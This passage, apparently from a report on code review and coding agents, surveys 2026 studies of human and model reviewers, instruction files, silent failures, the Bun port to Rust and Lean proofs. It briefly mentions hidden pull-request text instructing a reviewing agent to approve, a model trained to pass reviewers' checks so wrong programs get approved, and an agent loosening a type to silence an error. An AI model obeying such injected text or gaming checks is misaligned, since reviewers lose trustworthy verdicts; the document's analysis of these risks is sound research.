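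Bacchelli and Bird, who studied code review at Microsoft, identified three purposes besides finding bugs: keeping to a common style, spreading knowledge, and keeping the team aware of how the codebase was changing. According to Monperrus, reviewers there wrote mostly about style, minor improvements and intent, and a later Microsoft study concluded that reviews "do not find bugs", meaning deep errors of logic. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues, 2026) cites similar evidence from open-source projects, where only about 15% of the changes that came out of review affected what the program did. Most of the others concerned things like structure and documentation.

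So if reviewers miss subtle errors in model-written code, the problem partly predates language models. But review does seem to help with bugs. Yang and colleagues also cite research linking greater participation in review to fewer defects after release.

A reviewer can expose a mistake by asking a simple question. In the earlier postage example, the code charged 12 euros for any country missing from the table. A reviewer might ask a junior developer where the 12 came from. The junior would remember taking it from a test, and both would see the problem. If an agent wrote the line, there may be nobody who can answer.

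### Does knowing that a model wrote the code help?

Reviewers who know that a model wrote some code might read it more carefully. Khojah and colleagues tested this on 32 practitioners from 20 organisations. Each participant reviewed four Python files of about 77 lines, with up to ten minutes for each, while an eye tracker recorded where they looked. People had written all of the code, since it came from open-source projects as they stood before October 2021, and the researchers planted some faults in it. In two of the four files, they labelled certain passages as the work of an AI tool and quoted the prompt supposedly used. Other participants saw the same passages without labels.

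Participants looked at labelled passages for longer. The difference was negligible for short, simple passages, but for one of 25 lines it was about 15 seconds, or 60%. Their eye jumps were about the same length with and without the label. Khojah and colleagues treat short jumps as a sign of line-by-line reading, so they conclude that participants took more time but were no more thorough, even though many said they had been. That conclusion may be too strict, since participants could have spent the extra time thinking harder about the code. The researchers chose not to count how many of the planted faults participants found, so nobody knows whether the extra time helped.

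Twelve participants said they had changed their criteria for labelled code. Those who trusted AI more expected the logic to be sound and concentrated on style and consistency, while those who trusted it less concentrated on the logic. Concentrating on style and consistency is riskier when code is plausible but wrong.

The most useful part of the label may have been the prompt. One labelled function looked roughly like this:

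```python
# Prompt: a formula that turns Celsius into kelvins
def celsius_to_kelvin(degrees, interval=False):
    """Convert a temperature in Celsius to Fahrenheit."""
    return degrees if interval else degrees + 273.15
```

The description mentions Fahrenheit, but the calculation gives kelvins. A reviewer who checks the prompt can see that the calculation is right. Of the fourteen participants who used the prompts, five treated them as requirements to check the code against, seven used them to understand what the code was doing, and two did both. Only the first use can reveal that the code does something other than what was requested.

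*Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) surveyed 239 practitioners. Most said they initially trusted AI-authored pull requests less than human-authored ones, but their reasons for stopping a review and the checks they would do were largely the same for both.

*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) studied practitioners' views by collecting 38,709 articles and Reddit threads and using language models to extract the main ideas from a sample of 3,100. Some practitioners wrote that polished code makes reviewers less careful, and one described seniors "rubber-stamping code that looks idiomatic but hides subtle bugs". Others had become more sceptical and read every line. Many complained that nobody could tell them why the code was written as it was, so they had to work out its purpose before they could judge it.

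Agarwal and colleagues used these accounts to build a theory that heavier workloads and polished code make reviews shallower, while scepticism makes them deeper. They present the theory as hypotheses to test because the documents record opinions, some come from companies that sell review tools, and language models may have written others. An experiment by Wen and colleagues gives some support to the claim about polish. Students in it approved more wrong programs after the model had been trained to pass the kind of checks the students used.

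### When the code doubles

Reviewers' workload is easier to measure. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer set a target in June 2025 for engineers to use AI to merge twice as many pull requests within twelve months. By April 2026, each active developer was submitting an average of 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2 in early 2025. The total number of pull requests had grown 3.1-fold but the number of reviewers only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to review.

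| Share of pull requests with | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Only silent human approval | about 50% | about 50% |
| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

A typical reviewer still left comments in about three reviews a month, while the number of approvals without comments roughly doubled. Some of the additional approvals were probably given without a careful reading, although a reviewer can also read carefully and find nothing to comment on.

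Reviewers did not review AI-written code more lightly than other code. When He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size, those labelled as AI-authored received about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer from the first human review to the merge. But review became lighter for all pull requests, and by the end of the study period about 90% of them carried the AI label.

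To see whether more bugs were getting through, He and colleagues checked whether the author of each merged pull request opened a bug fix in the same repository within seven days. This was 5.3 percentage points more common after AI-authored pull requests than after others, compared with a base rate of 45.5%. But busy authors open more pull requests of every kind, so the researchers used new features as a placebo, since a bug in the earlier change shouldn't cause its author to open one. New features were also more common after AI-authored pull requests, by 4.8 points. The estimated excess of fixes over this placebo was only 0.3 points (slightly less than simple subtraction gives), which could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.78). Within 14 days, it was 0.6 points (*p* = 0.63).

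This is some evidence against a sudden, large increase in obvious bugs, but He and colleagues call it only suggestive. Their measure counts fixes unrelated to the earlier change and misses fixes by other people. It also covers only two weeks, while the median defect in Foresight-SWE, the benchmark of later bugs, was fixed 88 days after it was introduced. And because human review declined for both groups, comparing AI-authored pull requests with others can't show the effect of that decline.

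They also estimate, less reassuringly, that at the level of AI use reached in April 2026, developers opened 2.6 times as many bug fixes as before, but only 1.8 times as many pull requests overall. The additional fixes may have repaired old faults or new ones, and the data don't show which.

### Who reviews the agents?

It is unclear whether agents' code gets less review than people's in open-source projects. In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) found that 61% of 33,596 pull requests by agents had received no reviews, in projects with at least 100 stars on GitHub. That figure is misleading without a comparison. The table below compares agents and people only in projects with pull requests from both, using percentages calculated from the study's counts.

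| | Written by agents (9,616) | Written by people (5,574) |
|---|---|---|
| No review | 28.9% | 34.5% |
| Reviewed only by AI | 41.0% | 34.7% |
| Reviewed only by people | 5.7% | 16.5% |
| Reviewed by both | 24.4% | 14.3% |

In these projects, agents' pull requests were less likely than people's to go without review. At least one person took part in reviewing about 30% of pull requests in each group. But about a quarter of the human comments on agents' pull requests were instructions to an AI tool, for example to fix a failed check, compared with under 2% on people's pull requests. Duma and colleagues did not judge the quality of the other comments, and counted "thanks" in the same category as detailed criticism.

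Agarwal and colleagues found that the share of merged agent pull requests on GitHub that no person had reviewed fell from over half in mid-2025 to about 14% in early 2026, the usual rate for human pull requests. But in 40.1% of cases, the only person who had examined an agent's pull request was the developer who had started the agent. Agents' work gets more independent review than people's if this developer counts as an independent reviewer, and less if not. The developer is the right person to catch a misread request, because they know what they asked for, but they may be a poor judge of effects on unfamiliar parts of the project.

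It is also uncertain whether AI-generated code takes more discussion to review. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which AI-generated code took people 11.8% more rounds to review, but He and colleagues found no such difference at their company.

### Models as judges

If people can't keep up, a second model could check the first one's work. Cuadron and Gupta tested this with code from their chains of requests. They took 109 wrong implementations by each of ten models and paired each one with the same model's correct implementation of the same request. Each of the ten models then judged all 2,180 implementations without knowing which model had written them. A reviewer could write and run tests before accepting the code, rejecting it or abstaining.

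| Reviewer | Wrong code accepted | Correct code rejected | Pairs with both verdicts right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 77.0% | 7.8% | 18.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 88.9% | 2.8% | 9.7% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 90.5% | 1.2% | 3.7% |
| Kimi K3 | 92.4% | 3.5% | 6.7% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 92.9% | 1.2% | 6.5% |
| GLM-5.3 | 94.4% | 1.2% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 94.8% | 1.6% | 4.8% |
| GPT-5.6 | 54.9% | 41.5% | 12.9% |
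| GPT-6.1 | 41.6% | 57.1% | 8.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 40.4% | 58.4% | 8.6% |

Seven of the models accepted nearly everything, and the three GPT models rejected about half. Overall, the verdicts were right 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Suppose Opus 5.5, the best of these reviewers, judges 1,000 submissions, 100 of which are wrong. It would reject 23 of the wrong submissions and about 70 of the 900 correct ones, so three out of four rejections would be false alarms. Of the submissions it accepted, 8.5% would still be wrong. GPT-6 Astra would reject 60 of the wrong submissions but also more than 500 correct ones, and 9.7% of the submissions it accepted would be wrong.

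The reviewers wrote tests that ran the code in at least 94% of reviews, but the reviews with such tests were hardly more accurate. In 12.8% of pairs, the wrong implementation failed the best reviewer's tests and the correct one passed. Tests based on the request alone have a different weakness, because they can require details that nobody asked for. In a smaller experiment, Cuadron and Gupta had four models write such tests, and the developers' own correct code passed them only 30% to 56% of the time.

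The reviewers also tended to judge their own code more leniently, even when nothing identified the author. The three GPT models accepted 68% to 82% of their own wrong implementations, but only 37% to 52% of those by other models. A plausible reason is that a model that misreads a request when writing the code misreads it the same way when reviewing.

This was a hard test, because the agents had probably fixed most of their obvious errors before they submitted the code, but reviewers of agents' code need to catch the subtle errors that remain. A few implementations may have failed because of faulty hidden tests, though at least one correct version had passed them each time.

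### Where model review does help

Yang and colleagues report much better results. They collected pull requests that had introduced known bugs, 1,000 from open-source projects and 800 from a large company's private code. Human reviewers had found half of the open-source bugs before the merge, and the other half surfaced later. A model received each pull request's title, description and changed lines, along with the whole project and its earlier history. It was not told that there was a bug, and it listed problems in order of severity.

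Claude Opus 5 had the best result on the open-source projects, with the known bug among its first five comments in 71.9% of cases. The rate was 79.6% for bugs that human reviewers had caught and 64.2% for bugs found only after the merge. Five months earlier, the best result was 47.7%, by Opus 4.6.

The same Opus 5 accepted 88.9% of the wrong implementations in Cuadron and Gupta's experiment. Much of the contrast probably comes from differences in the task and scoring. Yang and colleagues gave credit for one right comment out of five and did not penalize false ones, and every pull request contained a known bug. A model that has to give a single verdict must also decide whether a possible problem is real and serious enough to reject the work. The bugs were different too. People had already noticed and described all the bugs in Yang and colleagues' collection, and most of them probably came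 from human code.

Information about the project also matters. On the company's private code, the models' success fell by up to 25.5%, partly because more of the bugs could not be confirmed from the changed lines alone. Instructions that encouraged the model to explore the project raised performance by up to 5.8% and the cost by 10%. A team of agents raised performance less, by 4.7%, and cost more than five times as much.

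A list of five comments, one of which usually names a real bug, could be valuable to a person with time to check them, but much less so to an automatic process that has to merge or reject the code. Even people may not benefit. Yang and colleagues cite an experiment in which expert developers with model-written reviews found more minor problems but no more serious ones, and saved no time. The review commands in the Foresight-SWE experiment also brought only modest gains in avoiding later bugs.

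### Agents and maintainers find different bugs

A reviewer can also report real bugs that are not the ones people most want fixed. The evidence comes from *PROBE* (Paina, Müller and colleagues, 2026), not the earlier benchmark of the same name. It lists 2,457 bugs that were present in 20 open-source projects on 1 January 2025 and that maintainers fixed over the next 18 months. Ten models searched the code from that date without access to the fixes. They audited whole projects, most of them probably written by people, so this is only indirect evidence about reviewing a model's changes.

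The best run found 20.8% of the listed bugs, and in no run did more than 8.1% of the reports match one. The other reports were mostly right as well. A panel of models confirmed 84% of a sample of them, and a human grader who checked some of the panel's verdicts agreed with 93% of the conclusive ones. But the agents and the maintainers had found different kinds of bug:

| Kind of bug | Share of maintainers' fixes | Share of agents' reports |
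|---|---|---|
| Wrong arithmetic or comparison | 9.9% | 18.5% |
| Degenerate value not handled | 9.1% | 13.9% |
| No branch for a supported kind of input | 18.0% | 7.7% |
| Missing entry in a lookup or dispatch table | 5.1% | 0.7% |
| Advertised feature not implemented | 4.7% | 2.6% |

An invented function contains one bug of each sort:

```python
def area(shape):
    if shape.kind == "circle":
        return 3.14 * shape.radius    # should be the radius squared
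    if shape.kind == "square":
        return shape.side ** 2
    # nothing for rectangles, which the program also supports
```

Anyone who knows the formula can find the first bug by reading one line. A reviewer can find the second only by knowing that the program supports rectangles and noticing that they are missing. Agents can do this, and the average run reported 400 missing branches, nearly as many as the 439 on the maintainers' list, though probably not the same ones. But model reviewers' relative weakness at finding such omissions is worrying, because unfinished work and missed cases are among the most common errors in agents' own code.

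Bugs that appear only in a particular environment also made up a larger share of maintainers' fixes (10.8%) than of agents' reports (4.7%), as did bugs that are visible only on the screen (3.8% and 0.7%). People come across such bugs by using the software, while the agents mostly read the code.

The agents' reviews resembled one another much more than they resembled the maintainers' reviews. Other models found 87% of the listed bugs that GPT-5.6 Luna had found in all nine of its runs, but only 5% of those it had never found. A second model reviewer may therefore catch few of the bugs that the first one misses.

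### Should people stop reviewing code?

Monperrus argues that independent agents, rather than people, should review most code changes. A person who reads hundreds of lines of consistent, plausible code will struggle to find a subtle error in it, and will tend to approve it because it looks right and the tests pass. Human review also becomes a bottleneck as agents write more code. An independent agent could find defects, enforce style and explain the change to the team faster and more cheaply. People would review a change only when the agent was unsure or the change was risky.

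The criticism of human review fits the evidence well. At the company that set out to double its output, reviewers mostly handled the extra load by approving pull requests without comment, and participants in the eye-tracking experiment had no special method for reviewing labelled code. By the end, the company had itself moved towards Monperrus's proposal and was automatically approving some pull requests after an AI review.

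The case for the replacement is weaker. Monperrus cites agents' success on more than 80% of SWE-bench tasks as evidence that they are capable enough, but the benchmark measures how well they write code rather than how well they review it. The models in Cuadron and Gupta's study handled nearly all single requests correctly but could barely tell right from wrong in a finished implementation. As evidence that agents can review code, the essay cites systems whose comments are comparable to those of human reviewers. Yang and colleagues consider human reviewers' comments a poor standard because they include trivial points and leave out valid ones. Monperrus also describes agents' reviews as deterministic, but in *PROBE*, only 57% to 63% of what one run reported reappeared in another run of the same model.

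Monperrus accepts that a single agent will miss defects, and proposes requiring several to agree. Based on the results of the review experiment, if Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra both had to approve and judged independently, 31% of the wrong implementations would get through, along with only 38% of the correct ones. A group of agents would also miss some of the same defects. Someone can hide text in a pull request that instructs the reviewing agent to approve it, a risk that human reviewers don't pose and that Monperrus calls unsolved.

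The best argument for Monperrus's side is that Opus 5 pointed to nearly two-thirds of the bugs that nobody had caught before the merge, and models are improving quickly at this. That is a good reason to run a model reviewer on every change, but a weaker reason to remove the human reviewer, since no experiment described here shows that a model's approval is strong evidence that a change is correct.

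Monperrus would keep human review for architecture, regulated systems and changes whose correctness depends on requirements that no agent has seen. The last exception is broad, because much plausible but wrong code is wrong because of something that nobody wrote down. Neither the agent nor the team can always tell in advance which changes depend on such unwritten requirements.

Many practitioners want rules somewhere in between. One practitioner quoted by Agarwal and colleagues wants people to write any code that touches security, authentication or core data structures, and a lead engineer to review it. Others would require human approval only for important changes and leave routine ones to automated checks. Such rules direct attention to code known to be dangerous, but they wouldn't have caught the shop's discount error unless someone had classed a pricing rule as important.

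### Which errors get through?

Review works best on errors visible in the changed lines, such as a reversed comparison, an unhandled empty list, or a `catch` block that hides a failure. A tired person may overlook these, but model reviewers are good at reporting them. The main exception is code that looks like a solution. For example, a reviewer may accept the file check that compares the start of a path unless they know that `..` can lead outside the allowed directory.

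Errors that depend on code outside the changed lines are harder to catch. The new version of `find_user` is fine on its own, but it breaks another file that expects an empty result for an unknown name. Yang and colleagues found that model reviewers did worse on bugs that require reasoning about code outside the change, and on large pull requests with many kinds of change. Human reviewers miss them too. Two experienced contributors reviewed the Pytest change that broke conda environments by removing lines with an accidental effect that those environments relied on.

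Some errors show up only when the program runs, such as a screen that stays on "Generating…" or a database lookup that is 20,000 times too slow. Human and model reviewers mostly read code rather than run it. Even Opus 5 ran code in only 9.7% of its steps in Yang and colleagues' study, and some of its failures came from relying on a misleading description or comment. Using the new feature for five minutes may reveal more than another careful reading.

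Finally, a reviewer can find some errors only by knowing what the code was for. The agent that discounted each item over $40 wrote clean, sensible code for a rule that another shop might well have, so a reviewer who sees only the diff has no reason to object. A reviewer who also has the original request, "10% off orders over $40", can spot the mistake in seconds.

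## Can a model be mentored like a junior developer?

A reviewer who spots the shop's discount error can correct the code in minutes. If a junior developer wrote it, the reviewer can also explain the mistake, and the next time the shop announces an offer, the junior will probably ask whether the discount applies to each item or the whole order. Mentoring works because one correction changes later work and juniors gradually learn when to ask before writing code.

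### What engineers expect of juniors and agents

Dong, Sampath and colleagues (2025), in *From Correctness to Collaboration*, interviewed 15 engineers at a large technology company. Most had mentored juniors and used AI agents every day. The engineers wanted much the same from both: readable code, small steps, respect for the team's conventions and early discussion of the design. They complained that juniors stick to the wording of a ticket and miss the bigger picture, and that agents similarly carry out a prompt without considering the consequences.

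The engineers expected juniors to grow out of this by asking questions, watching how the team works and learning from reviews, but they expected an agent to stay as it was unless the user gave it better instructions. One engineer had fixed bugs in an agent's code by hand, and the agent reintroduced them after the next prompt.

Dong and colleagues recorded expectations at one company and did not measure how juniors or agents improved. Real juniors don't always ask, either, and one engineer warned against working "in a hole for three days" before telling anyone.

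For *From Junior to Senior*, Feng, Yun and Wang (2026) asked ten senior engineers how they had learned and how they teach. One mentors by asking juniors why they chose an approach and what they expect to happen next. Another said that you have to take down the production database once "so you know not to do it", and a developer who has done that probably won't need a written reminder.

### Corrections in conversation

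A language model calculates the probability of each new token from two things:

```text
p(next token | context, weights)
```

The context is the text the model works with, including the request, the files it has opened, the output of its commands and the conversation so far. The weights are the numbers that training adjusted, and they stay the same while people use the model. If a user writes that the discount applies to the whole order, that sentence becomes part of the context and can improve what the model writes for the rest of the conversation. The next conversation starts with the same weights but without that sentence.

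A correction can also disappear before the conversation ends. The context has a maximum length, so many tools replace the older parts of a long conversation with a summary. If the summary leaves out the correction, the model no longer has it.

This explains behaviour that would be bizarre in a junior developer. In Cuadron and Gupta's experiment, GPT-5.6 redesigned decorators it had written one request earlier, because the new conversation contained nothing about them except the code and the project's history.

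### Notes that the model rereads

The usual remedy is to write the correction down. Many coding tools look for a file named `AGENTS.md` or `CLAUDE.md` and add its text to the context at the start of every conversation. Some tools also let the agent save its own notes, often called memory. In both cases the model rereads the correction each time, and its weights stay the same.

Dong and colleagues analysed 91 such instruction files from the same company. Some engineers had tried to give the agent something like experience. In one project, the agent had to update `lessons_learned.md` after every task and every error. Dong and colleagues didn't test whether that prevented errors, but two experiments from 2026 tested whether instruction files in general make agents' code more correct.

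*Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested four combinations of agent and model on 438 Python tasks. Three hundred came from popular projects without instruction files, so the agents generated the files. The other 138 came from 12 lesser-known projects whose developers had added their own.

| Comparison | Average change in success | *p*-value |
|---|---|---|
| Generated file or no file, popular projects | −0.5% | 0.87 |
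| Generated file or no file, lesser-known projects | −2% | 0.37 |
| Developers' file or no file, lesser-known projects | +2.4% | 0.21 |

None of these differences is statistically significant. The agents did follow the instructions, which led them to explore and test more and raised the cost by over 20% on average. The developers' files did significantly better than the generated ones (*p* = 0.038), so the content seems to matter somewhat.

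The experiment probably underestimates how much a good file can help. Many of the original requests in the lesser-known projects were too vague to test, so Gloaguen and colleagues had a model rewrite them as detailed descriptions of about 210 words. That made the tests fairer, but it also supplied some unwritten requirements that a file might have contained. The tests also checked what the code did but not whether it followed the project's conventions, and Gloaguen and colleagues recommend using the files for those conventions.

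In *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, Khatri (2026) tested newer models on real changes from three Python projects. The agents received no context file, the whole file, or a set of wiki pages that they could open when needed. They attempted each task three times under each condition.

| Condition | Claude Code (Sonnet 4.6), 15 tasks | Codex (GPT-5.5), 17 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| No file | 53.3% | 58.8% |
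| Whole file in the prompt | 55.6% | 56.9% |
| Wiki pages on demand | 55.6% | 52.9% |

The experiment was too small to rule out a useful effect. It had only a 57% chance of detecting a difference of 30 percentage points, by Khatri's own calculation.

Khatri also examined attempts that failed only a few tests, and concluded that the agents lacked skill and not knowledge of the project. In one task, the program had to renew an access token before it expired. Codex renewed it only after the server had rejected a request. In invented code:

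```python
# what the task required
if token.expires_soon():
    token.refresh()
send(request)

# what the agent wrote
if send(request) == "rejected":
    token.refresh()
    send(request)
```

The distinction between skill and knowledge is less clear than Khatri suggests. A mentor who saw this code would say "renew it before it expires", and a current model could almost certainly make the change. That instruction was missing from the file because nobody knew this task would need it. Similarly, models repaired about nine in ten of the latent defects in Foresight-SWE after reading a description of each, while a general reminder about edge cases helped only some models. Specific corrections seem to work much better than general advice, but someone has to find the error first.

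A file can also supply a useful fact before anything goes wrong. In one of Khatri's projects, the file warned that the full test suite took more than 20 minutes. Claude ran the full suite 3.67 times per attempt without the file, 2.44 times with it and 1.67 times with the wiki. The counts come from only four tasks, so the difference could be chance, but the warning plausibly helped because it gave Claude information that the code doesn't show and that Claude could use immediately.

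### Waiting for the next model

Retraining changes the model's weights, so its effects last from one conversation to the next. The company that makes the model decides when to retrain it and which examples to use. A team can report an error, but the next version may still make the same error.

New versions can still improve a great deal. Claude Opus 5.5 completed about twice as many of Cuadron and Gupta's chains without a mistake as Claude Opus 4.8. A team that switched from the older model to the newer one might have seen far fewer errors without teaching the model anything. The new model would still need to be given the shop's discount rule, and what reviewers had learned about the old model's usual mistakes might no longer apply.

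A company could train an open model on its own corrections. One engineer in Dong and colleagues' study wanted something similar, an agent that had learned from the engineer's review comments on 1,500 changes. Such training would need a good measure of success, since rewarding whatever reviewers approved would also reward the errors they missed.

### Knowing when to ask

A junior who isn't sure about the discount can ask the shop's owner. Karpathy complained that models don't ask for clarification, and some of Dong and colleagues' interviewees agreed. One had expected an agent to describe two possible solutions and their trade-offs, then ask which to use.

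The instruction files show why it is hard to decide when an agent should ask questions. Some engineers told the agent to ask when it lacked information and to offer two to four possible answers, but not to ask if it could find the answer with its tools. Under another instruction, the agent had to infer what a test should check from its name if the user hadn't described it. But a name like `test_discount` doesn't specify whether the discount applies to an item or an order.

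Suppose a question takes five minutes of a developer's time and a wrong guess takes five hours to repair. Asking saves time on average whenever the chance of guessing wrong is above 5 in 300, or about 1.7%. Even an agent that guesses right 95% of the time should ask, because guessing would lead to an average of 15 minutes of repairs per request. But twenty questions a day would take up an hour and 40 minutes, and a tired developer might start answering them carelessly.

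The agent also needs some sign that it might be wrong, such as disagreement between several attempts at the same request. If three attempts apply a discount to the whole order and two apply it to each item, the tool can ask the user which is right. Comparing attempts wouldn't have helped with the Astropy bug in Mehta's experiment, which Claude misread in the same way in all five runs. Agents may therefore fail to ask when a question is most needed. A confident junior can also misread a request and not ask, but colleagues who hear the junior describe the plan may notice the mistake.

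In an observational study by Kumar and colleagues, cited by Dong and colleagues, developers who communicated more with an agent completed more tasks successfully. The communication may not have caused the success, because developers who know a project well may both have more to say and notice more errors. A better test would remove one requirement from each request, let half of the agents ask about it, and compare how the two groups' code does on hidden tests. It would also need to include complete requests, to measure how often the agents ask unnecessary questions.

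### Turning lessons into checks

Teams can also have a program check for the error instead of relying on the model to remember the lesson. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) describes how this worked in a personal assistant that runs about 40 scheduled jobs using several language models. Over eight weeks, Wu documented 22 failures that occurred while every automatic check reported success. They lasted between 13 hours and 60 days.

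One of the errors was a missing import. Wu fixed it in one place, and two days later it was back in eight. An automated tool had added a new check to eight scripts without the import that the check needed. In invented code:

```python
try:
    level = os.environ["CHECK_LEVEL"]   # nothing imports os
    check(report, level)
except Exception:
    pass                                # send the report anyway
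```

Every script hit an error on the second line, ignored it and skipped the check, but all the tests still passed. Unlike a junior developer who had forgotten a lesson, the tool that added the code had never benefited from the first fix, because it existed only as a changed line in another file.

Wu describes three ways a developer can respond to an error: fix the line, write down a general rule, or write a scanner, a small program that searches the whole codebase for the same kind of error. By the end of the study, the system had 23 rules and 14 scanners, including one for missing imports. Wu found that the only errors to recur were those that had been fixed without adding a rule or scanner.

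Another incident produced a rule that is easy to automate. A nightly job asked a model to find themes in the user's notes. After a request failed because of a malformed character, the script collected its own error messages as if they were notes, and the model turned them into an analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis", which the system sent to the user. The central fix was to send error messages to a separate output stream:

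```bash
echo "HTTP Error 400"        # ends up among the notes
echo "HTTP Error 400" >&2    # goes to the error stream
```

A scanner can search every script for the first version. A written rule would work only if whoever edits the next script, human or model, applied it.

The record of no recurrences is limited evidence, since some scanners had existed for only a few weeks and each detects only the pattern its author described. Wu also ran the system, classified the incidents with Claude's help and had Claude draft the paper. Wu acknowledges that the checks in place beforehand could not have fully prevented any of the 15 incidents. The checks added afterwards would at least partly block 13 of them from happening again. People found about 70% of the silent failures by reading the system's output and noticing something odd.

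Checks can fail silently too. The program that ran Wu's checks looked for each check's code under one name, but 67 of them stored it under another. It therefore ran this:

```python
exec("")   # runs no code, raises no error
```

All 67 checks passed for months because an empty program never fails. Wu now tests each new check by breaking the system on purpose and confirming that the check reports the failure. A junior developer who skips a check may say so when asked, but nobody thinks to ask about a check that always passes.

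### Porting Bun with a million checks

The same approach can work on a much larger scale if a project already has good tests. Bun is a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser. Sumner (2026), in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, describes how Claude translated Bun's 535,496 lines of code from the language Zig to Rust in 11 days, with up to 64 copies of the model working at once. Sumner supervised the translation and works for Anthropic, which makes Claude and owns Bun.

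Bun's tests are written in TypeScript, so the same tests could check the Rust version. On Linux they make nearly 1.4 million comparisons. Sumner merged the new version only after he had confirmed that the tests were really running and every test had passed on all the supported systems.

At least two other copies of Claude also reviewed each change, each in its own conversation. They didn't see the reasoning of the copy that had written the code, and their instructions were to find out why the code was wrong. One caught code that compiled and looked plausible but released a piece of memory while another library was still using it.

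When the same problem kept appearing, Sumner changed the instructions instead of correcting each line. Some copies of the model wrote workarounds and added long comments justifying them, so Sumner told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph to justify it. The problem stopped within hours. Early on, copies working in the same folder kept undoing one another's changes, and Sumner banned the commands responsible.

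This is probably the closest example in these sources to mentoring a model, because one correction changed the work of dozens of copies. It seems to conflict with the experiments on instruction files, but Sumner's rules addressed problems that had just occurred, and separate reviewers applied them to every change. There was no comparison without the rules, so nobody can tell how much they contributed.

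By July, users and developers had found 19 regressions in the port, all since fixed. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. In simplified form:

```text
Zig:   assert(graph.insertStale(file) == index)
Rust:  debug_assert!(graph.insert_stale(file) == index)
```

Both lines add a file to a list and check its position. The Rust line worked in the debugging version of the program, but in the version users receive, Rust removes everything inside `debug_assert!`, including the code that adds the file. As a result, some web pages stopped updating properly when a developer edited them.

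Another regression resembles the invented postage value. Claude had used 64 as a temporary size for a block of memory, and a comment described it as a stand-in. That size reduced the number of long file names Bun could store from 8.4 million to about 270,000, too few for some real projects. A test with a few thousand files would not have come close to the limit.

The first stable Rust version, *Bun 1.4* (jarred, ciro and colleagues, 2026), came out on 20 August. Two weeks later, *Bun v1.4.1* (jarred, 2026) fixed 202 issues. Some of these may be bugs much older than the port, but 19 is probably now too low a count of porting errors. The port also removed some old bugs. In a test by the database company Prisma, the old version's memory use passed 900 megabytes after about 96 repetitions, while the Rust version's peaked at about 118 megabytes after 4,096 repetitions.

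Few requests come with a standard of correctness as complete as Bun's, where the old program already defined what the new one should do and its tests had accumulated over years. For a new feature, someone first has to decide what the correct result is.

### What a proof guarantees

Tests cover only the inputs that someone chose, whereas a mathematical proof can cover every possible input. In a language such as Lean, a programmer or a model writes a program, a statement about it and a proof of that statement. A small checking program then verifies each step and rejects any that doesn't follow, however convincing the proof sounds.

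The guarantee is that the program satisfies the statement, so the statement has to be right. Here is a very bad sorting program in Lean, with a valid proof:

```lean
def sort (xs : List Nat) : List Nat := []

theorem sort_is_ordered (xs : List Nat) :
    (sort xs).Pairwise (· ≤ ·) := List.Pairwise.nil
```

The first line defines a function that takes a list of numbers and always returns an empty list. The theorem states that the numbers in the result are in ascending order, which is true because an empty list has nothing out of order. The author forgot to require that the result contain the same numbers as the original list. If the theorem included that requirement, it could not be proved for this program.

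A missing requirement is easier to notice in a sorting program than in the shop's discount, because everyone knows what sorting means. An agent can write a specification that wrongly applies the discount to each item, write matching code and prove that the two agree. The proof will be correct, but the customer with two $30 items will still pay $60. A person has to read the specification to notice that the rule is wrong. This may be easier than reviewing the code if the specification is much shorter, but it requires the same knowledge of the shop.

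A specification can also describe the world wrongly. The Pytest developers who broke conda environments had followed the official definition of a virtual environment, which required a file that conda's folders lacked. Proving that their function recognised every folder that met the definition would not have prevented the error.

A proof also depends on assumptions about the computer. The textbook proof of the faulty binary search holds for integers of unlimited size, but not for Java's. In Lean, whoever writes the proof has to choose which kind of integer the program uses. With 32-bit integers and no limit on the length of the list, the proof would fail where the program adds the two positions.

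A correct specification lasts much better than advice. Suppose the specification of `find_user` requires an empty result for an unknown name. If an agent rewrites the function with no memory of earlier conversations, the checker will still reject any version that raises an error instead. But the checker enforces only what someone wrote down, and people often learn of a requirement when something breaks.

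### Juniors who learn with these tools

If specifications and reviews increasingly depend on people, those people need to know what good code looks like. The seniors in Feng and colleagues' study had learned this mostly before AI, by reading a lot of code and making mistakes. Each of the ten juniors had worked full-time for a year at most, and nine had used AI tools for all or most of that time.

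Feng and colleagues gave the juniors 30 minutes to repair a web application that stopped responding without an error message. It had three bugs, and the juniors could use Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent. Five fixed all three bugs, three fixed two, one fixed one and one fixed none. Afterwards, half the juniors rated their understanding of the code at two out of five.

The juniors' average confidence in coding without AI fell from 3.9 to 3.3 out of five. This is weak evidence that the tool harmed them. The group was small, nobody did the task without AI for comparison, and a difficult debugging exercise might make anyone less confident. Feng and colleagues did not test what the juniors had learned. The trials mentioned earlier did test learning, and their results suggest that how much people learn depends on how they use the tool.

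Several juniors feared losing their ability to think critically, and one disliked putting their name on code without knowing why it worked. Some also asked colleagues fewer questions. One junior's mentor said that any further questions could go to ChatGPT. That may be fine for basic questions, and several seniors recommended it for those. But another junior pointed out that an AI can't explain a decision if the reason exists only in someone's head, as many of the missing requirements do.

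A senior gave an example of what inexperienced programmers might accept. Asked to fix a type error, an agent may simply loosen the type. An invented case in TypeScript:

```typescript
let price: number = form.value;  // error: the form returns text
let price: any = form.value;     // no error, but "20" + 5 is now "205"
```

The second line satisfies the request to remove the error. To reject it, a reviewer has to know why the type was there.

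Feng and colleagues suggest that seniors review juniors' prompts as well as their code. Five seniors tried this with the records of the debugging task and noticed habits that the finished code wouldn't have shown. One junior had kept prompting without reading the answers, and the bug was still there after the fifth attempt. Others had never used basic tools such as a debugger. The seniors could give specific advice about these habits, but the study didn't follow the juniors to see whether the advice helped.

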